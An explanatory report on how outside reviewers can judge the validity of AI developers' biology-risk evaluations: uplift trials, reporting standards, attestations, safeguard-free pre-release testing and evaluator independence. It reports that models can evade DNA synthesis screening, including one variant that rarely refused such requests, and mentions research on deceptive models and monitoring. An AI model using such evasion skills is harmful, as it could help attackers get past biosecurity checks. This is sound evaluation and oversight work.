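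SecureBio uses the term "correlate of uplift" for a test result that correlates with trial results. The idea comes from vaccine research. Once researchers know that a certain level of antibodies is associated with protection from a disease, they can measure antibodies in a new vaccine's recipients without waiting to see who falls ill. With a reliable correlate of uplift, a developer could use a test before release to estimate how much a new model would help a novice in a laboratory.

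Vaccaro and colleagues propose doing this with a regression, a formula that predicts uplift by giving each test score a weight:

uplift = (weight 1 × score on test 1) + (weight 2 × score on test 2) + …

Researchers would choose the weights that best fit past trials, then apply them to a new model's scores to predict uplift. If the predicted uplift exceeded a limit set in advance, the developer would run a full trial.

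Two or three trials are too few to estimate the weights. With two trials, a straight line will fit the results perfectly whether or not the test predicts anything. With three, even a test unrelated to uplift has a one-in-six chance of ranking the trials in the right order. The correlation across three trials would have to be above 0.997 to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.63 across ten. A formula with eight tests has eight weights, and with only three trials, countless sets of weights would fit the data equally well but give very different predictions for the next model.

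Measurement error in the trials makes this worse. If each trial measures the gap in completion rates to within about 8 points either way, as Active Site's did, the real differences between successive models may be too small to detect.

Newer models tend to score higher on nearly everything, so if uplift also grows from year to year, scores on almost any test, including a general exam, will correlate with it. To show that the VCT predicts uplift better than general ability does, researchers would again need models whose biological skill and general ability diverge.

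A convincing data set would have roughly these features:

- ten or more comparisons between a model and an internet-only group, using the same tasks and similar participants
- models that range from weak to strong, including some whose biology is unusually good or bad for their general ability
- enough successes in each group to measure uplift precisely
- a prediction from the test scores, published before each new trial

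The last of these is the most persuasive, because a formula that someone has fitted to old results can fail badly on new ones.

Researchers could collect the comparisons faster by testing several models in one trial, with a single internet-only group for all of them. METR's post notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding a model is straightforward. Each model would still need its own group of participants. At the present group size, five models and the internet-only group would require 456 people.

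Researchers could also check whether test scores predict smaller outcomes, such as particular mistakes. SecureBio suggests searching a trial's conversations for places where a model led people into a mistake, then checking whether the model shows the same weakness on a test of the same method. The reanalysis of the DNA assembly task is a first step. It provides many more observations than a count of who finished, and a link between a test and one particular mistake is easier to establish than a link with success over eight weeks. But fixing one mistake may not help people finish if they then get stuck on the next.

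Test developers are already trying to make their tests more like everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI thinks that tests built from the neat figures in scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of failed experiments and conflicting observations. BioBasicsBench is therefore a promising candidate for a correlate of uplift, but only trials can show whether its scores track uplift more closely than VCT scores do.

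Vaccaro and colleagues give two different standards for calling a proxy "valid". In their main text, they suggest that a safe task should explain at least 25% of the variation in results on a similar task. In their appendix, they recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25, which is far weaker because it explains only about 6% of the variation (0.25²). A developer could meet the second standard with a test that barely predicts how much a model helps people.

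The appendix also includes an example in which experts rate how similar a proxy is to the dangerous task, and a formula converts the rating into a probability that the proxy is valid. A similarity of 0.78 gives a probability of 88%, and a similarity of zero still gives 68%. Vaccaro and colleagues chose the formula's parameters for illustration and say that real ones would have to come from data. Until someone collects those data, a similarity rating is an expert opinion about relevance and cannot replace a trial.

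### Why hacking is easier to test

In computer security, the test is much closer to the real task. Hackers work on computers, so testers can build a simulated network with the same kinds of software and weaknesses as a real one and let a model attack it without harming anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on such networks. A model that gets in, moves from machine to machine and takes control has done nearly the whole task, so testers do not need a separate study to find out whether it could follow its own advice.

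A test on a simulated network is like a road test on a closed track. It can still mislead, because the network may be easier to attack than a real one if no defenders are watching and responding. A reviewer would want to know how closely the network matches the targets in the threat model, and can investigate this by adding defenders or copying a real company's system more closely, whereas no one can make a biology test more realistic by adding a dangerous pathogen.

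The advantage is smaller when the question is how much a model helps a person. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial in which people attempted hacking challenges with and without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and participants with technical backgrounds 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Comparing only those who finished may understate the benefit, because weaker participants who could finish only with AI's help may have lowered the AI group's average speed.

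Refusals also complicated the result. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the models and their safeguards together, unlike Active Site's trial, which ran with the safety classifiers off.

Biology comes closest to this position when the work is done on a computer. For example, when a model designs pieces of DNA for ABC-Bench, software checks the design. A laboratory could then build a harmless version and see whether it works. Repeating this for many designs would show how often those that pass the software check also work in the laboratory, without recruiting novices.

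## What reviewers can confirm from reports and from direct access

A reviewer can check more of the seven premises when the developer lets them see more. Most outsiders see only a published report. Some evaluators also get to test the model before its release. A reviewer usually also has to inspect the developer's private questions and raw results to judge what the developer's own score means.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) uses "confirmation" to mean examining how a developer ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusion. In biology, for example, an outsider might check that questions about laboratory protocols represent the bottleneck that experts identified and are suitably difficult. The forum contrasts this with a "robustness" assessment, in which outsiders test the model again using methods they choose. This can contradict the developer's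 conclusion, but it does not examine the developer's test.

| What the reviewer has | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| A published report | Whether the developer named an actor and a bottleneck, how it calibrated the score, and some of the elicitation |
| An attestation | Whichever facts the signer examined, such as how many questions concern each bottleneck |
| The model | Whether the developer saw it at full strength, and whether other tests give a similar picture |
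| Private questions and raw results | Coverage, the influence of general ability, calibration and elicitation |

However much the developer discloses, reviewers need evidence from elsewhere for two premises. An independent panel of experts has to judge whether the capability is a bottleneck, and trials with people have to show whether test scores predict what participants achieve.

### What a published report can show

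*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most detailed standard for judging these reports. Researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI, Stanford and elsewhere wrote it after consulting 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what the developer should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, what result would rule a capability in or out, and a sample question |
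| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, who marked the answers and how often markers agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version of the model, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were and how they worked, or why there were none |
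| Interpretation | 5 | What would prove the conclusion wrong, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, because a test marked by people raises different questions from one marked by software.

The standard covers only how a test is reported, not how good the test is. Its checklist has no item on whether the model would have done as well on a test of harmless biology, or whether scores predict success in a laboratory. A developer could therefore get full marks for a test that measured only general knowledge, as long as it described the test completely. A complete description would still be useful, because it lets other people find the fault. Ho and Berg noticed the impossible threshold in Anthropic's planning trial only because Anthropic had published it.

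Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts graded most of the tests separately, then resolved their disagreements with a third analyst. They sent their grades to the companies' safety teams and invited objections.

Of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report partly met 16, and at least one fully met eight. These totals flatter the developers, because they combine the best parts of all three reports. The account of any single test was much thinner:

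| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | The best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed improvement but not how well the model did against experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

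None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. The three that matter most to a reviewer are sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what result would have proved the conclusion wrong. An outsider can hardly judge a test's coverage without sample questions, and needs the other two to tell whether a low score rules out a dangerous capability.

Anthropic described the 33 questions in its private test of bioweapons knowledge as covering specific steps on the path to a weapon. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or plan and reason, or whether a broad summary would be marked correct. They suggest publishing one example question, with hazardous details removed if necessary. I would want an outsider to pick it at random, since a developer will naturally choose one of its better questions.

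The three graders had also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that deciding whether a report meets a criterion takes subjective judgement. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so other developers' reports would probably have scored lower. All three reports came out before STREAM did, so the grades do not show how developers responded to it.

Even with a complete report, readers cannot see what the developer decided not to mention. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites evidence that some developers have reported results only from models with safeguards already on, which makes the underlying model look weaker than it is. It also notes that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A reviewer who suspected something similar would need a record of every test the developer had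 run, including those left out of the report.

### Signed statements about withheld details

Some details are too hazardous to publish. STREAM proposes that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's signed statement in its report. Reed and colleagues gave credit for a missing detail if the developer had withheld it for security reasons and supplied such a statement.

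The value of an attestation depends on what the signer claims to have checked. "We have seen the withheld material and have no concerns" gives a reader almost no information. A much more useful attestation would say that four virologists read 50 randomly chosen questions, judged 41 of them relevant to a named bottleneck, and did not see the model's answers. A reader could then conclude that most of the test was relevant and would know that the virologists had not checked the marking.

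Signers can also confirm facts without judging whether the test is valid. They might verify that the developer fixed its threshold before testing began, or that the model had the tools the report lists. These facts are useful, and checking them requires no knowledge of biology. Deciding whether a question represents a real bottleneck takes expertise in both biology and testing, so signers should specify in their statement which kind of check they did.

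Attestations can also come from the developer instead of the reviewer. In November 2026, Apollo Research, which examines whether models behave deceptively, agreed to carry out an assessment inside OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI's attestation helps with accuracy but adds no independent confirmation.

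### Testing the model directly

An evaluator with access to the model can test it directly instead of relying on the developer's scores. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

SecureBio tested several variants of the same underlying model. Some had all the safeguards ordinary users would meet. One had the external filters on biological content switched off but could still refuse. Another, which evaluators call "railfree", had neither the filters nor the trained tendency to refuse. Comparing the variants separates what the model can do from what its safeguards allow, which is essential for ruling out a dangerous capability.

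The railfree variant also let SecureBio measure skills that tests of the ordinary version would have missed. In one exercise, a model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers describing it. GPT-6.2 Astra's versions achieved between 78% and 107% of the original tools' performance. On a test of evading the safety screening that DNA suppliers use, it scored 69.8%, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8%. On SecureBio's written tests, some scores rose and others fell. Together, these results supported the conclusion that the model remained highly capable but had not made a distinct leap.

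SecureBio considered its finding about safeguards the most important. With the outside filters off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests on the screening task, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. The episode is good evidence that outside testing can change a product before launch, but it did not require checking whether OpenAI's own capability tests were valid.

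SecureBio's access improved between April and June. In April, it had one week to test GPT-5.5 and no railfree variant. Three of its biologists, with 36 years of combined laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. Two of them found it hard to judge how much the model knew because it kept refusing questions in their specialties. By June, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* could include results from a railfree variant.

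A pre-release test may still not reflect the model users eventually get. In April, the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World Class Bio. Two months later, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of roughly 59% for GPT-5.5. Further training, a different set-up or different treatment of refusals could explain the six-point gap between the two GPT-5.5 scores. Whatever the cause, a developer that had used the April score to rule out a capability would have needed to reassess that conclusion.

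### Why two evaluators can share one mistake

If an outside evaluator and a developer both report a high score on the same test, their results are only partly independent evidence of danger. Versions of the VCT appeared in all three of the reports that Reed and colleagues graded, and SecureBio runs it in its own assessments. SecureBio is also part of a group that will build the VCT into the European Commission's system for assessing models. If the VCT leaves out a skill that novices need, none of these results will reflect it.

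A calculation shows how little a repeated test may add. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model can help an attacker. The test gives a high score to 90% of models that can help and 10% of those that cannot. However, there is a 30% chance that the test really measures general knowledge, in which case any modern model will score highly. After one high score, the chance that the model can help is:

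(0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3) ÷ [(0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3) + (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3)] = 0.72

If a second evaluator runs the same test and also gets a high score, the chance rises only to 74%, even if each evaluator's random errors are independent. The second result helps rule out random error, but not the possibility that the test measures the wrong thing. If the second evaluator instead uses an equally good test whose flaws are unrelated to the first test's, a high score raises the chance to 86%.

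Tests with different names may still share a flaw. SecureBio's Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology tests follow the VCT's design, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence of validity than agreement between the VCT and a practical task that another group designed. Ideally, a second evaluator should start from the same threat model but write its own questions, in a different format and with different experts. If the two tests disagree, reviewers can learn something by working out why.

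SecureBio does take precautions against another shared problem, leaked questions. It commits in its published principles to keeping some questions entirely to itself and comparing models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. It also plants distinctive strings of text in its tests so that it can search for leaked copies. It gives developers only summary results, which makes it harder for them to train a model to pass particular questions. These precautions make memorised answers a less likely explanation for a high score. But they also mean that few people can judge SecureBio's questions, so readers of a robustness assessment have to trust the evaluator's private test instead of the developer's.

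### Inspecting the developer's own questions and results

A reviewer has to see the developer's test to find out whether it is valid. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of check a methodology review and wants reviewers who understand both test design and the relevant science. It recommends starting early, while the developer can still change the test. A methodology review cannot catch errors that appear only when the test runs, so the forum pairs it with replication. Because rerunning everything takes a lot of resources, reviewers usually focus on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold.

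For a full inspection, a reviewer would first need all the questions, the list of bottlenecks they represent and a dated copy of the threshold. Raters could then build the coverage table and look for questions that give away their answers. The reviewer would also need the model's response to every question, including failed attempts, and a log of all runs.

The failures are especially important for a rule-out. Imagine a test of 200 tasks with a threshold of 50%. The model completes 90, or 45%, and the developer concludes that it lacks the capability. A reviewer reads 55 of the 110 failed attempts and finds that in 11 of them, a faulty tool or a formatting error ended the attempt before the model reached the biology. The same is probably true of about 22 of all the failures. Leaving those out gives:

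90 ÷ (200 − 22) = 51%

If the model had completed all 22, its score would have been 56%. Both figures are above the threshold. No one could discover this problem from the overall score. SecureBio found a milder version when it read GPT-5.5's work on ABC-Bench. The model reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple coding errors, such as bad indentation.

The clearest public examples of outside scrutiny do not include such an inspection. Reed and colleagues note that several developers share many details of their evaluations with bodies such as national AI safety institutes. This lets those bodies judge the questions, but it is not the same as publishing a verdict on whether the questions measure what the developer claims. The outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1's risk determination worked from public evidence, and their doubts about one test's budget remained unresolved.

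Some outsiders have seen private test questions because they wrote them. The consultancy Deloitte supplied Anthropic's 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, and Gryphon Scientific worked on two of the tests in OpenAI's report on o3. But test writers are poorly placed to judge their own work independently. Asking these organisations to review one another's questions, using a shared list of bottlenecks, would be an easy improvement because they already have staff who can handle the material safely.

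In November 2026, OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access to its internal evidence through agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on what each assessment needs, the evaluators may see training and evaluation data, source code, monitoring systems and non-public versions of the model. They can also talk to OpenAI's researchers.

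Of the four assignments, Transluce's comes closest to a check on validity. Transluce will look for gaps and possible improvements in OpenAI's own tests of alignment (whether models behave as their developer intends). The other three assignments concern hidden misbehaviour, monitoring and what happens inside a model during training. None of the four is a review of OpenAI's biology tests, though the same access would make one possible.

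### Pay, scope, time and publication

A reviewer with full access can still be unreliable if the developer controls their income or what they may publish. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The letter asks companies to use evaluators that they do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose payment does not depend on what they find. The forum is an association of twelve research organisations.

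The forum's more detailed standard is AEF-1, whose full title refers to "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. It covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparency and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio reviewed its own assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra against AEF-1, which it had helped to write. Readers can challenge the published review, but it is weaker evidence than an outside audit.

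Pay is the most obvious pressure on evaluators. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, accepts nothing from others, and discloses which arrangement applies. It refuses any payment that depends on the results, but an evaluator may still hope that a satisfied developer will invite it back. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, seeded by the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator's income would then depend less on satisfying any one developer, provided that the developers did not also control which evaluators the fund supported.

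Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has serious gaps. A question on its checklist covers evaluation staff's current employment by the developer, so it can miss someone who has just left the company or hopes to join it. He cites an assessment of Anthropic in which the answer was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job there. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

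He also notes that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but does not clearly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Under the rules for American heart-disease guidelines, an expert with similar ties can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations affected.

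*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), an earlier post, describes overlapping staff, board members and funders among evaluators. Like sharing a test, this overlap matters because two organisations with the same backers and similar training may make the same assumptions. These ties do not show that any particular finding is wrong, and the field is so small that many of the people qualified to review a developer's tests have worked for a developer. But the ties are a good reason to disclose recent jobs, current negotiations and major donors' investments, and to include some reviewers from outside the field, such as specialists in educational testing.

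The scope of a review can shape its findings even when no one interferes in the analysis. For example, an evaluator invited to test safeguards will produce findings about safeguards. SecureBio chose its own methods for GPT-6.2 Astra, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance. Each of OpenAI's four embedded assessments has an agreed focus. Readers therefore need to know both what the evaluator examined and what it requested but did not get.

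**Time** limits what a reviewer can check before a launch. SecureBio had 18 days between first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report, while the Active Site laboratory trial ran for eight weeks. But much of the work does not depend on the new model. An outside panel can review the list of bottlenecks and the coverage of the questions months earlier, and the human baseline can be ready in advance. That would leave the days before release for elicitation, reviewing the new scores and checking for signs that the model has seen the questions. Reviewing the test before seeing the scores would also keep a disappointing or alarming result from influencing the reviewer's opinion of the test.

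**Publication rights** vary widely. METR (2026) disclosed in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post because it drew on sensitive information. SecureBio lets developers read its reports before publication and request the removal of confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings. It says whether any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence even if a conclusion rests on it, though Apollo can explain how the removal affects its findings.

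The power to block publication does the most damage when a developer can also choose among reviewers. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a test is invalid, and a competent reviewer approves 95% of valid tests and 20% of invalid ones. If the developer hires one reviewer, who approves the test, the chance that it is invalid falls to 8%. Now suppose the developer quietly hires three reviewers and publishes only a favourable review. If the reviewers' errors are independent, at least one will approve an invalid test 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The chance that a test with a published approval is invalid is then 17%, about twice as high as with one reviewer.

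Announcing each review before it begins would prevent this, because readers would notice if the result never appeared. The announcement would only need to name the reviewer, the test and the question the review is meant to answer. Medical researchers register trials in advance for much the same reason.

### What pledges and rules require

In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. An auditor could assess those practices by checking that staff followed the company's procedures, without checking whether a biology test measures a dangerous capability.

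OpenAI says its four November agreements support its commitments under the accord. Thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the agreements fall short of an earlier promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Under the agreements, access depends on what each assessment needs. Such access could be enough to review biology tests if it included the questions, the answers and the log of runs, since a reviewer would have little use for most of what an ordinary employee can see.

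The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to requiring evidence of validity. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to evaluations with internal validity, meaning that the result does not come from faults in the test, and external validity, meaning that the result holds outside the test. They are also expected to use qualified independent evaluators in many cases and to give them "appropriate" access. The code does not define "appropriate" in practical terms, so a developer and a reviewer could disagree about whether it includes access to private test questions.

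The qualifications of evaluators are also still under discussion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about their expertise and independence. For biological tests, it would be useful to require that the team include someone who has recently done the laboratory work in question and someone who knows how to validate a test. A regulator could also ask developers to state briefly, for each of the first six premises, what the evidence is and who checked it, and reviewers could start with any entries left blank.
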